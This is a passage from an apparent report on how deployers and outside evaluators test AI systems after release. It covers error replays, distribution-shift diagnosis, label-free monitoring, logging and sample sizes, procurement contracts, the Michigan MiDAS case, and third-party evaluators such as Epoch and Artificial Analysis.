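4. For cases that are still wrong, swap one part of the system at a time, such as the model, the instructions or the search tool.

The control, which runs the same case again unchanged, is needed because AI outputs vary, and a set of known errors can only stay the same or improve when rerun. It is also the step people are most likely to skip, since repeating the same case looks pointless. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study in which researchers put radiology examination questions to GPT-4 and repeated them several months later. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. That figure combines random variation with any changes OpenAI had made to the model in the meantime,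 so the control and the corrected run should take place close together on the same version.

Suppose the hospital samples 200 apparent errors in its discharge summaries. In 30 of them the reference was wrong, which leaves 170. When the system is rerun on the same data, it gets 17 of the 170 right. With corrected data, it gets 102 right. About 17 of those would have been right without the correction, so the correction accounts for about 85 cases, or half of the 170.

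The 85 is a net figure, and the hospital can't say exactly which cases it consists of. A summary that was right with the corrected data may have been right by chance. To judge a single case, the hospital has to run it many times with the old data and many times with the corrected data. If the summary is right in 3 runs out of 10 with the old data and 9 out of 10 with the corrected data, the old data caused most of the errors, though the system was also inconsistent.

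The person who corrects the data has to avoid hindsight. Suppose a bank's system approved a loan that the borrower later failed to repay, and the bank reruns the application with corrected data. If the bank adds the missed payments to the file, almost any system will reject the application. The corrected file should contain only what was true and available on the day of the decision, such as an existing debt that the credit agency had left out.

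Replaying only the errors also can't show whether the corrected data would make some correct summaries wrong. This may happen, particularly if the system was built around the old data's quirks, so the hospital should rerun some of its correct summaries with the corrected data and subtract any new errors from the gain.

In the example, 68 cases stay wrong even with corrected data, so the hospital moves to the last step and swaps parts of the system for these cases. Suppose 27 are correct with a different search tool, and 7 are correct in a new control run with the original tool. The search tool then accounts for about 20 of the errors. However, swaps can mislead when parts interact, as models and harnesses did in Liu and Han's coding tests. A part that looks faulty may just be a poor match for the rest of the system, and some errors may disappear only when two parts change together.

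### Systems that look up documents

Many AI systems search a collection of documents and give the passages they find to a model, which writes an answer from them. If a nurse asks such a system for the maximum dose of a drug and gets the wrong number, the fault may lie in the documents, in the search or in how the model used the passages.

To tell whether the data or the system failed, a reviewer who knows the correct dose reads the passages the system retrieved, preferably without seeing its answer, and checks whether they contain that dose. A passage about the right drug can still lack it, for example because it gives the adult dose when the nurse asked about a child, or because it breaks off just before the relevant row of a table. If the dose is not in the passages, the reviewer searches the whole collection for it.

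| What the reviewer finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The collection lacks the answer or holds only an outdated one | Data failure, if the deployer maintains the collection |
| The collection holds the answer but the search missed it | System failure, in the search |
| The search found the answer and the model still got it wrong | System failure, in the model or its instructions |
| The search found a current and an outdated answer together | Data failure, unless the supplier promised to prefer the current one |

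A reviewer can confirm the diagnosis by giving the model the correct passage and asking the question again. If the model answers correctly more often than in reruns without the passage, the missing passage was a cause. If the search had already found the passage, the reviewer can supply it first alone and then with the other passages. If the model answers correctly only when it gets the passage alone, the other passages are interfering.

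In the physics test, some models found the right document but misused it. One problem was set in a four-dimensional spacetime, and two of the weaker agents applied a similar paper's five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. In another case, the agent running Opus 5.5 took its starting values from a relevant paper, although the question gave different ones. It didn't make this mistake in the round without web search. This may be chance, since there was only one run with search and one without, but removing the search tool seems to have prevented the error.

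A right answer doesn't prove that the search worked, either. Chandra and colleagues found that accuracy changed little without web search. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 49 to 46, and Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. They concluded that the models had memorised much of the physics literature. A hospital's system might give the correct dose from memory while its search tool is broken, and nobody would notice until the recommended dose changed. The reviewer can test for this by withholding the correct passage and checking whether the answer stays the same.

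### When the error rate rises

A replay explains individual errors, but a deployer may also want to know why a system's overall error rate has risen. One common reason is that the system now receives harder cases. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to build or test a system and the cases it now receives.

Suppose a system gets 5% of easy cases and 25% of hard ones wrong. When 80% of cases are easy, its overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. If only half are easy, the rate rises to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%, although the system is no worse at either kind of case. If the deployer observes 19%, the new mix explains 6 points of the 10-point rise and leaves 4 unexplained.

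In general, let p be a kind of case's old share of the total and q its new share, and let e be its old error rate and e′ its new one. The change in the overall rate is then

Σ (q − p) × e + Σ q × (e′ − e),

where Σ means adding up over all kinds of case. The first sum is the effect of the new mix, and the second is the effect of changed error within each kind.

This simple version needs an old error rate for every kind of case, and some kinds may be entirely new. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing error rates only on cases common to both periods. They train a second, simple model to guess whether a case is old or new, and give the most weight to cases that it can't place. Call the old cases P, the new cases Q and the shared ones S. R_P(x) is the error rate on cases like x in the old data, R_Q(x) is the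 rate in the new data, and E with a subscript means the average over that set of cases. The rise in error then splits into three parts:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The first part is large when familiar but difficult cases have become more common, and the last is large when the system does badly on cases that were rare or absent before. The middle part measures how much the error rate has changed on similar cases. It corresponds to the 4 points in the example but may not equal them, because it weights cases differently. If all the extra error fell on hard cases, the middle part would be about 2.5 points, because hard cases make up 50% of the new cases but only 32% of the shared set under the paper's formula.

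When accuracy drops by more than a different mix of people can explain, the cause can still be missing data rather than a deteriorating model. In their main example, Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Their method attributed about 2 points of the drop to the different mix of people, and about 6.3 points to people who looked alike in the data but had different chances of having a job in the two states. The model was identical in both states, so it can't have deteriorated. Those chances differed because the researchers had deliberately left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, it reached 70% in Maryland.

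The 4 points in the example could have several other explanations. "Hard" may be too broad a category. Suppose hard cases used to be split evenly between complex ones, with a 15% error rate, and very complex ones, with a 35% error rate, averaging 25%. If 90% of the new hard cases are very complex, the error rate on hard cases rises to 33% and the overall rate to 19%. A change in the mix of cases within the "hard" category would then explain all 4 points.

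A fault in the data feed or a change in what counts as correct could also raise the error rate within one kind of case. Guan and colleagues give the example of new clinical guidelines, under which patients with the same test results may receive a different diagnosis. The supplier may also have changed the model, which the deployer can check by running a set of old cases through the current system. If the system still errs on 5% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones, the model probably hasn't got worse at that work, and the deployer should look at the data and the reference outcomes first.

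Knowing which part of the accuracy loss is large helps in choosing a repair. In another of Cai and colleagues' experiments, the training data contained nobody over 25, and almost all the accuracy loss on the general population came from unfamiliar cases. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but too many young ones, the researchers gave the older people more weight, which raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without any new data.

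The method compares only two sets of cases at a time, fails if they have nothing in common, and explains average error but not the error of the worst-served group. It also needs reference outcomes for both old and new cases.

### Watching for failure without reference outcomes

The outcomes needed to check an AI system's results often arrive late. A bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults, and a hospital may never learn whether every summary was correct. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in the system's inputs and outputs alone.

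Unusual inputs are a poor guide to whether the data or the system failed. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a tumour-detection model on tissue images from five hospitals. Three used the same scanner and served as the reference. The other two each used a different scanner, and their images differed greatly from the reference by every measure the researchers tried. At both hospitals, two of the measures were about 25 times as large as the normal variation.

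The model did worse at only one of the two hospitals. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a random tumour image a higher score than a random healthy one, fell by about 0.25 there and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. On one measure, the images had shifted more at the hospital where performance did not fall, by about 270 times the normal variation compared with 130. An alarm based on unusual images would have gone off at both hospitals, wrongly at the one where performance had not fallen.

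The model's confidence was a better guide. Guan and Zhou averaged how far its tumour probabilities lay from 50% and doubled the result, giving an index from 0 (complete uncertainty) to 1 (complete certainty). The index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where performance dropped and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. This evidence is limited because the 40 batches of images tested, 20 from each hospital, came from only two hospitals. An index that happened to suit both would have worked on every batch. The index would also miss errors the model makes with high confidence. For example, a system that copies a stopped drug from an old pharmacy list would not necessarily be less certain than usual.

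AUC can also miss problems, because it depends only on how the model ranks cases. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of models that predict kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted from the true risks. A hospital that treats everyone above a 20% predicted risk could then treat too many or too few patients, even though the AUC stayed about the same.

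Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between versions of a model as a warning sign. They build the model's final layer so that they can draw many slightly different versions of the model, all plausible given the training data. They then take batches of normal cases and record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main model in each batch. Once the model is in use, they calculate the same figure for each new batch and raise an alarm if it is higher than 90% of the values from normal batches, so about one normal batch in ten triggers a false alarm.

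Tests of the method used three public datasets on which models were known to do worse than in training. The table gives the share of trials in which the method raised an alarm.

| Test data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Newly collected everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tumour images from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

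The method's results are strong for tumour images but not for heart disease. With 20 heart cases it missed three failures in four, and even with 50 its detection rate varied widely between repeated experiments. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that small batches give noisy results. An older method, Detectron, did better on the heart data, detecting 57% of failures with 20 cases and 82% with 50, but it needs the original training data, which a hospital may not have or may not be allowed to keep.

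Nguyen and colleagues also tested their method on hospital records, with a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 continued to perform well in later years, and the method raised few false alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added increasing numbers of patients of other ages, its performance fell and the method raised an alarm. The method requires someone to build or retrain the model's final layer, so a deployer that rents a closed model can't use it without the developer's help.

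An alarm of this kind doesn't identify the cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening falls sharply. Subscribers may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave, or a fault in combining two data tables may have filled in zeros for people who are listening as much as ever. The recorded figures can look the same in both cases.

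Assuming the wrong cause makes an estimate of a model's performance much less accurate. Leest and colleagues estimated the model's current F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of leavers it catches with the share of its warnings that are right. A method that assumes subscribers have changed was off by 0.01 when they had, and by 0.16 when the table fault was the cause. A method that assumes a recording fault was off by 0.05 when there was one and by 0.41 when there wasn't.

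When nobody yet knows the right answers for new cases, evaluators can use older cases to estimate the effect of data faults. They take older cases with known outcomes and damage them in the way the new data appear to be damaged. They give more weight to cases that resemble the current subscribers, judging the resemblance only by data that the faults haven't affected. They then run the model on these cases, remove one fault and run it again. The difference between the two results estimates how much the deployer would gain by repairing that fault.

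In a 12-week trial on real subscription data with five artificial faults, fixing the most conspicuous fault would not always have helped most. In week 6, the system failed to load the profiles of a large share of subscribers, but fixing this would have helped little, and correcting how it recorded payment types would have helped most. In week 12, replacing out-of-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have identified fewer of the subscribers who left.

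These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers created the faults themselves, mostly assumed that the deployer had already identified them, and used tables of data, which are easier to damage in a controlled way than conversations or documents. The method also missed the sharpest decline in the trial, in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled and the model's performance dropped. Performance would have dropped even without the artificial faults, and the researchers could not establish why.

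## What must a deployer record and be able to test?

A hospital can properly rerun the system that wrote a faulty discharge summary only if it still has the patient's record as it stood when the system read it. If the pharmacy has corrected its medication list since then, a rerun will probably give the right answer, and the hospital won't learn that outdated data caused the error. A deployer therefore has to keep records before anything goes wrong. Six kinds of record are enough for most purposes.

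| What to save | What the deployer can't detect without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, including any documents the search tool found | Data failures, because the source may have changed since |
| Exact versions of the model, instructions and tools | System failures that began with an update |
| Outputs, before anyone edits them | Whether the system or a member of staff introduced an error |
| Human corrections | Errors that staff routinely catch, and how much work this takes |
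| Later outcomes | Errors that looked right to everyone at the time |
| A random sample of cases judged by people | Errors that nobody noticed, and so the true error rate |

The model version is often the hardest thing to record, because a supplier can change a hosted model without telling its customers. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators review a system again whenever its model changes, but they observe that deployers rarely have the information from developers that they need to run their own tests. A deployer without that information can still log the time of every output and rerun the same set of past cases each week to find out roughly when the model changed.

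Counting only staff corrections underestimates the error rate, because staff correct only what they notice. Suppose they correct 40 of 1,000 summaries, which suggests an error rate of 4%. A reviewer then reads the original versions of 100 randomly chosen summaries, without knowing which ones staff had corrected. The reviewer finds errors in 10, of which staff had corrected 4. The true rate is probably nearer 10%, and staff miss more than half of the errors.

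Outcomes can also mislead. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether those it turned away would have. If its system wrongly rejects good applicants, its repayment figures may still look excellent. To find these errors, the bank needs people to judge a sample of the rejected applications.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, warn that average accuracy can hide a decline in one group of patients. A hospital can detect such a decline only if it records which group each patient belongs to. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of what outside auditors need, likewise lists true outcomes and protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity, among the data for comparing groups. Where such records exist, outsiders can use them to compare groups in detail. *Applied and Filtered*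 (2026) used five years of real decisions at a public employment agency to examine how different groups fared at each stage of recruitment and how this changed over time.

Logging every input creates a privacy risk because it gives a hospital a second copy of its patients' records. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends collecting as little data as possible and anonymising it early. But a hospital that removes all identities can't match a summary to what later happened to the patient. It can instead replace names with codes, store the key to the codes separately and delete the logs once the outcomes are known.

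### How many cases people have to judge

Storage is cheap, while expert judgement is not. The number of cases that people have to judge depends on how precisely the deployer wants to know the error rate. For a random sample, the usual formula is

n = z²p(1 − p)/d²,

where n is the number of cases, p is the expected error rate, d is the margin of error, and z depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. To estimate an error rate near 10% to within 2 points, a hospital needs 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02², or about 865 judged cases. A margin of 1 point would take four times as many, and a margin of 5 points only 139.

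The hospital needs another 865 cases for each group it wants to measure this precisely. If 5% of its patients speak little English, a random sample of 865 will include about 43 of them, so the hospital can estimate the error rate for them only to within about 9 percentage points. A change is also harder to measure than a rate. With 865 cases from before an update and 865 from after it, the hospital can estimate the difference only to within about 3 points, so it could easily miss a rise from 10% to 12%.

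If a clinician takes 15 minutes to judge a summary and costs $100 an hour, judging 865 cases will take 216 hours and cost about $21,600. That is more than the $20,000 a thorough evaluation was worth to each of the 100 deployers in the earlier example. Being small doesn't help a deployer much, because a clinic that produces N summaries a year still needs a sample of n/(1 + (n − 1)/N), where n is the full sample of 865. A clinic with 1,000 summaries a year would have to judge 464 of them, nearly half.

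Statistical methods can reduce the work. Dolin and colleagues recommend choosing which cases people should judge, instead of picking them all at random, and checking the results in planned stages so that testers can stop early when the answer is clear. They also recommend that the hospital decide beforehand on the largest acceptable drop in performance, τ. If M₀ is performance at launch and M₁ is performance now, the test is whether M₀ − M₁ is greater than τ. Their paper covers only models that make predictions, such as a diagnosis or a risk score, and not models that write text, for which even deciding what counts as an error takes more work.

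### Pooling the work

Suppose 20 hospitals use the same summary software and each judges 44 random cases. The combined 880 cases are enough to estimate an error rate near 10% to within about 2 points. Each hospital spends 11 hours, instead of the 216 it would need alone. Patient records stay at each hospital, which reports only how many cases it judged and how many were wrong.

The pooled rate is an average, so no single hospital can assume it applies locally. From its own 44 cases, a hospital can estimate its rate only to within about 9 points. If the true rates vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points, the pooled rate's margin of error as an estimate for all the software's customers grows from 2 points to about 3.

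But the differences between hospitals are useful in themselves, and a hospital working alone can't see them. If the average rate would produce 4 or 5 errors in 44 cases and one hospital finds 12, chance is an unlikely explanation. Since all 20 use the same software, that hospital should check first its own data feeds and settings, or whether its cases were unusually difficult. If all 20 have a high error rate, the shared product is the more likely cause.

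The hospitals have to count errors the same way for this to work. If one counts a missing allergy as an error and another counts only false statements, their combined total is meaningless. Singapore AISI notes that results for whole systems are hard to compare and that evaluators still lack shared reporting standards. The verification record that Kalkar and colleagues propose would be a reasonable start. It lists the system's version and components, its permitted and excluded uses, the data that influence its results, and anything the evaluator left out.

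If every hospital ran the same test set on its own installation, the scores would be easier to compare. The group could write artificial patient records for the set, so that no real patient's data had to leave a hospital. But these shared cases wouldn't reveal that a particular hospital's pharmacy list was out of date, so each hospital would still need to judge some cases of its own.

Even scores alone can identify people. If a hospital reports one error among its two patients with a rare disease, colleagues may be able to guess who was affected, so the group should merge such small categories before sharing the figures. The supplier may also object that the scores are confidential. The hospitals must still decide whether to publish, because results they keep to themselves are a club good, available to the group but not to the public.

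### What hospitals test now

Many US hospitals do some of their own AI testing, though surveys disagree about how many. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on AI in hospitals, reports one survey in which 47.4% of hospitals did not check accuracy and 51.4% had no procedure for assessing bias. In another, 70.7% of the hospitals that had adopted AI checked its accuracy and 56.9% checked for bias. The review also reports that only 44% had tested for bias locally. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* also found limited evaluation on local data.

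These surveys probably overstate how well hospitals know their error rates. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes one set of questions, in which hospitals estimated how much of their predictive AI had gone through three types of evaluation on their own data: for accuracy, for bias and after launch. The researchers counted a hospital as doing a type of evaluation if it did it for most or all of its predictive AI. A hospital that checked 30 cases per model could give the same answer as one that checked 3,000. The questions also left out generative AI, which includes software that drafts notes. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* found that by 2025 more hospitals were using generative AI than predictive AI.

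Suppliers often have no plan to monitor their AI tools after release. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had such a plan.

Local testing can show that a model performs worse than its supplier reported. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Epic later overhauled the model, so these figures don't describe its current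 product. The researchers could test the model because the hospital had kept its scores and the patients' outcomes. Hundreds of other hospitals had been using the model, and most had no comparable research team.

### Michigan's unemployment agency

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system, MiDAS, to detect fraud in benefit claims. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that a later review of more than 22,000 fraud determinations found no fraud in 93% of them. In 2024, the state settled a class action covering about 3,000 people for $20 million. *Barriers to Evidence* attributes the review to the state's Auditor General, but the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency welcomes opportunity to work with legislature* (2017) suggests the agency did it. According to the 2017 statement, a computer program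 had decided about 22,000 cases on its own, and the agency was still reviewing another 28,000 that involved staff.

WCMU's *House lawmakers hear from state unemployment agency over 5th pandemic-related audit* (2024) describes a December 2023 audit, which found that the agency had also charged fraudsters too little in penalties and paid benefits to dead people. In its reply to the auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said that its ageing system and its dependence on a vendor had made it harder to make necessary changes. WCMU reported that the auditors would resume their audits once a new system was in place.

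The agency had chosen the consulting firm Deloitte in November 2022 to build that replacement for $78 million. In *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023), the agency advertised "easier access to its data" as one advantage, so it was paying partly for access to records of its own decisions. Palmer (2025), in *Unemployment agency balances legal duty with support for claimants*, announced a launch for summer 2026. But a new vendor doesn't by itself make an agency less dependent. In an April letter to Deloitte, Senator Warren's office (2026) questioned the record of outside vendors in state unemployment systems and the lack of transparency around their work.

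Four contract terms would reduce this kind of dependence:

- The agency can export every input, decision and correction in a usable format, at any time and at no extra charge. It can then give state auditors a random sample without asking the vendor.
- The vendor announces each change to the software and keeps a test copy of the previous version, so that auditors can rerun disputed cases.
- The agency may test the system, publish its error rates and give outside evaluators the same access.
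- These rights outlast the contract, so that the evidence survives a change of vendor.

These terms would have helped the later audits more than the people whom MiDAS falsely accused, and someone would still have had to check the system's determinations. Staff could probably have checked a random sample of 50 automated fraud determinations by hand within weeks of the launch, under almost any contract. They would have found an error rate of about 93%, give or take 7 points.

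A case in Idaho shows how much easier the work is when the records are available. People who received disability services there challenged the tool the state used to set their budgets. *Barriers to Evidence* recounts that the state produced the tool's training data, the weight it gave each variable, and the inputs and outputs for each person. The main dispute over access was a copyright objection from the publisher of a questionnaire that fed into the budgets. The court found the tool constitutionally deficient and ordered the state to redesign it and test its accuracy regularly.

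Michigan now uses AI to process applications for food aid. In Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), the law professor Michele Gilman argues that officials can't blame a vendor or the software when the system goes wrong. If she is right, officials need contracts that let them check the system for errors.

### Contracts that forbid testing

Some contracts forbid testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that nearly signed an AI product licence that prohibited any "test or review" of the product. The school, which had experts in AI governance on its staff, objected, and the supplier dropped the restriction. This suggests that the clause may have been standard text that other customers sign without noticing.

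*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of software that predicts which students are at risk of failing, points out that technical complexity and restricted access often make a contractual right to audit unusable. AI may also escape review if it arrives outside the formal purchasing process, as a donation, a subscription, or a new feature in software that the organisation already has.

Suppliers often cite trade secrets. In *Public Benefits, Private Vendors*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US non-profit, reports that it asked for the source code and error rates of fraud-detection software that Illinois used for unemployment benefits, and was refused on the ground that they were proprietary and confidential. Source code may well be a trade secret, but an error rate reveals almost nothing about how the software works, and a deployer can calculate it from saved outputs and outcomes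 without seeing the code. A contract can therefore protect the code and still let the deployer publish the error rate.

### Testing the whole system

A right to test is useful only if the tests resemble the system's real work. Singapore AISI recommends that evaluators access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and stored conversation history, but in an isolated copy so that testing doesn't affect live records. Tests of medical documentation software, for example, should involve summarizing conversations between clinicians and patients, not answering multiple-choice questions about medicine.

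Singapore AISI also suggests two ways to set a pass mark when no accepted standard exists. The deployer can list failures it will not tolerate at all, then fix and retest the system until they stop appearing. For other errors, it can compare the system with the previous version, similar products, or people doing the same work. If the hospital's own doctors leave a drug off 8% of summaries, a system that leaves one off 5% may be an improvement.

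Evaluators have to set these limits before seeing the results. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examined how crime laboratories audit software that interprets DNA samples. None of the audits described an observed failure as unacceptable or used one to rule out any type of sample. The laboratories often assumed that their analysts would spot the problem, but they had no evidence for this because they had tested only the software.

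Human testers are also hard to replace. Ho and colleagues describe a small NIST pilot, published in 2025, in which people tried out seven AI applications and experts separately rated the conversations. For one application, ordinary testers rated the risk at 5.00 out of 10 and the experts rated it at 3.58. For another, testers who were trying to make the application fail rated the risk at 2.24 and the experts rated it at 3.52. A hospital that relied on only one group could have misjudged the risk of either application.

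The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, plans to run such tests for many organisations at once. Under the plan described in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026), organisations in one sector, such as transport, would sponsor an evaluation and help design realistic tasks. Thousands of people would then do the tasks remotely with a commercial AI system and report what happened, including when they ignored its advice, worked around it or gave up. Evaluators would compare these results with those from an automated script running the same tasks. A large gap would mean that the product works well in principle but not with real users. A central "metrics hub" would turn the findings into regular indicators, such as how much rework the system causes.

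FRAME would spare each organisation the cost of its own testing and the risk of exposing its data. But it is still a plan, and Schwartz and Waters, who also co-wrote Kalkar's paper, offer no results yet. Because FRAME would use volunteers and stand-in tasks, it couldn't detect faults in a particular hospital's records. It would publish some headline indicators and give sponsors more detailed views, which makes it partly a public good and partly a club good.

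### What US law already requires

US federal agencies have less excuse than most deployers for not testing their AI. Ho and colleagues argue that existing law already gives agencies both the authority and the duty to keep evaluating it. The most specific requirements are in two memos that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. One requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI in realistic conditions before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. The other covers purchasing, and a contract that banned testing of high-impact AI would conflict with it. PA Times reports that 56 agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, 445 of them high-impact.

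The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 makes agencies set goals, measure results against them and explain any shortfall. Ho and colleagues think this approach suits AI well because it assesses whether a programme works, not only whether a model is accurate. They add that finding out whether AI caused an improvement requires a comparison group. A hospital could create one by introducing its software in a randomly chosen half of its wards first.

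Under the 1993 law, though, agencies learned to set targets they could easily meet. In its plan, the Social Security Administration aims to cut the time for a first decision on a disability claim to 215 days and relies on automation to reduce backlogs, but it says little about how it will measure the accuracy of the automated tools. Because the target measures only time, the agency could meet it with a faster system that made more mistakes.

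The 2025 memos also rest on executive authority, so a later administration can withdraw them. They bind only federal agencies, so Michigan's unemployment agency and private hospitals don't have to follow them, although either could copy the terms into their own contracts.

### Can small deployers afford this?

Most deployers can't pay for 865 judged cases, let alone 865 for each group, but they may not need that many. Singapore AISI advises evaluators with few resources to start with a small, focused set of cases, and a small random sample can rule out a very high error rate. If a clinic judges 50 random cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 6%. At 15 minutes a case, this takes less than two working days. If it finds 15 errors, it doesn't need a larger sample to know it has a serious problem.

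The clinic can save its inputs and outputs from the start and pay to have the outputs assessed only when there is a reason, such as an update or a run of complaints. It can also ask its supplier for test results from similar customers, or join a testing pool.

Sampling can still miss rare but dangerous errors. If a system recommends a fatal dose once in 1,000 cases, a sample of 50 has a 95% chance of containing no such error, and even the 20 hospitals' pooled sample of 880 has a 41% chance of containing none. To find such errors, deployers would have to report them to one another as they happen, or test the system on cases chosen to provoke them.

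## Which parts of a public agency's work do third-party evaluators already do?

A hospital can sample its own cases, but it can't test a model before release or see how a developer supervises its own AI. Outside organisations already do some of this work. Companies rank models on sale, research institutes check developers' claims, universities write tests, and the non-profit METR has examined unreleased models. They publish much of what they find, but little of it concerns the software hospitals buy.

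### Rankings of models on sale

Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm, ranks language models by its Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index is a weighted average of nine tests, with equal weight for office work, coding, science and general questions. The firm runs every model under the same conditions and publishes its prompts and scoring rules. One test has 657 private tasks in simulated email, sales and support software. A model gets no credit for a task if it changes something it should have left alone, however well it does the rest.

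Artificial Analysis tests models that anyone can pay to use, so unlike NIST's new programme, it doesn't have to wait for developers to volunteer them. Its *Benchmarking Methodology* says the firm measures the speed customers experience, not the maximum the hardware could reach.

A hospital would still learn little from the index about its note-taking software. The index covers mainly English text, and Artificial Analysis tests each model in its own set-up, without the hospital's search tool or pharmacy list. The firm reports two medical tests and a 16-language test separately, and the language test has only about 400 multiple-choice questions per language. AI models also do much of the marking. In the office-work test with the most weight, one of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judges each item. Using three judges limits the effect of any bias a model may have towards its own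 family, but all three companies have products in the ranking.

Artificial Analysis publishes its rankings for free, but the full analysis behind its *Q3 2025 State of AI Highlights Report* (2025) was available only to subscribers, who paid at least $3,000 a quarter. The firm produces both a public good (the rankings) and a club good (the subscriber analysis) from much the same work.

Arena, another commercial ranking, has members of the public compare models' answers and vote for the better one. It lets developers test private versions before release. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that researchers urged Arena in 2025 to cap the number of private versions and stop developers from withdrawing those that scored badly. Arena replied that every developer may submit as many versions as it likes, if Arena has capacity, and that large developers submit more because they build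 more models.

Equal rules don't remove the problem, though. If a developer submits ten equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one will be about 15 points too high on average, just by luck. Votes after the release should correct the score, but perhaps not before buyers have read about the launch.

### Checking what developers claim

Epoch AI, a research institute funded mainly by grants and donations, runs some tests itself and collects results from others. For most of the tests it runs, anyone can read the model's answers and see how Epoch scored them. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the company reported that the model scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. It attributed the gap to different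 settings but couldn't identify them, because testers often don't disclose theirs. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in a later comparison by Epoch, a single model scored from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

Epoch also examines claims that it can't test directly. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, saying the model was unusually good at hacking, and sceptics suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines public results from about 15 hacking tests. On these, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning known software flaws into working attacks, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics saw no advantage over GPT-5.5 because they used results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

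Epoch was less sure that the model had made a leap in finding new flaws. Among 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched their own software, so the extra searching may explain much of the rise. In curl, a piece of internet software that has been heavily checked, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

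This careful work gave the public a more useful answer than either Anthropic or the sceptics had, but it depended on other people's tests. Epoch read some of the scores off graphs that UK AISI had published and took others from OpenAI and Anthropic. UK AISI had scores to publish because it had tested the restricted model itself, as it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. If governments stopped publishing, institutes like Epoch would have to rely more on the companies whose claims they are checking.

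Universities and other research institutes mostly contribute the tests. Ai2, a US non-profit, built IFBench, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions, such as answering in three sentences or avoiding a certain word. Artificial Analysis added IFBench to its index in 2025 (Ai2, 2026), but has since removed it and now reports it separately. The arrangement suits both sides because an institute can write a test once, while somebody has to keep paying to run it on each new model. Some institutes both write and run tests. Toronto's Vector Institute, for example, has run 16 tests on 11 leading models.

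### METR's access to four companies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what AI agents can do without human help and whether they might cause serious harm. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 13 evaluations from March 2023 to November 2025, ten of them done with the developer's cooperation. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba that anyone could download, so METR, like CAISI, has needed the developer's consent mainly for American models.

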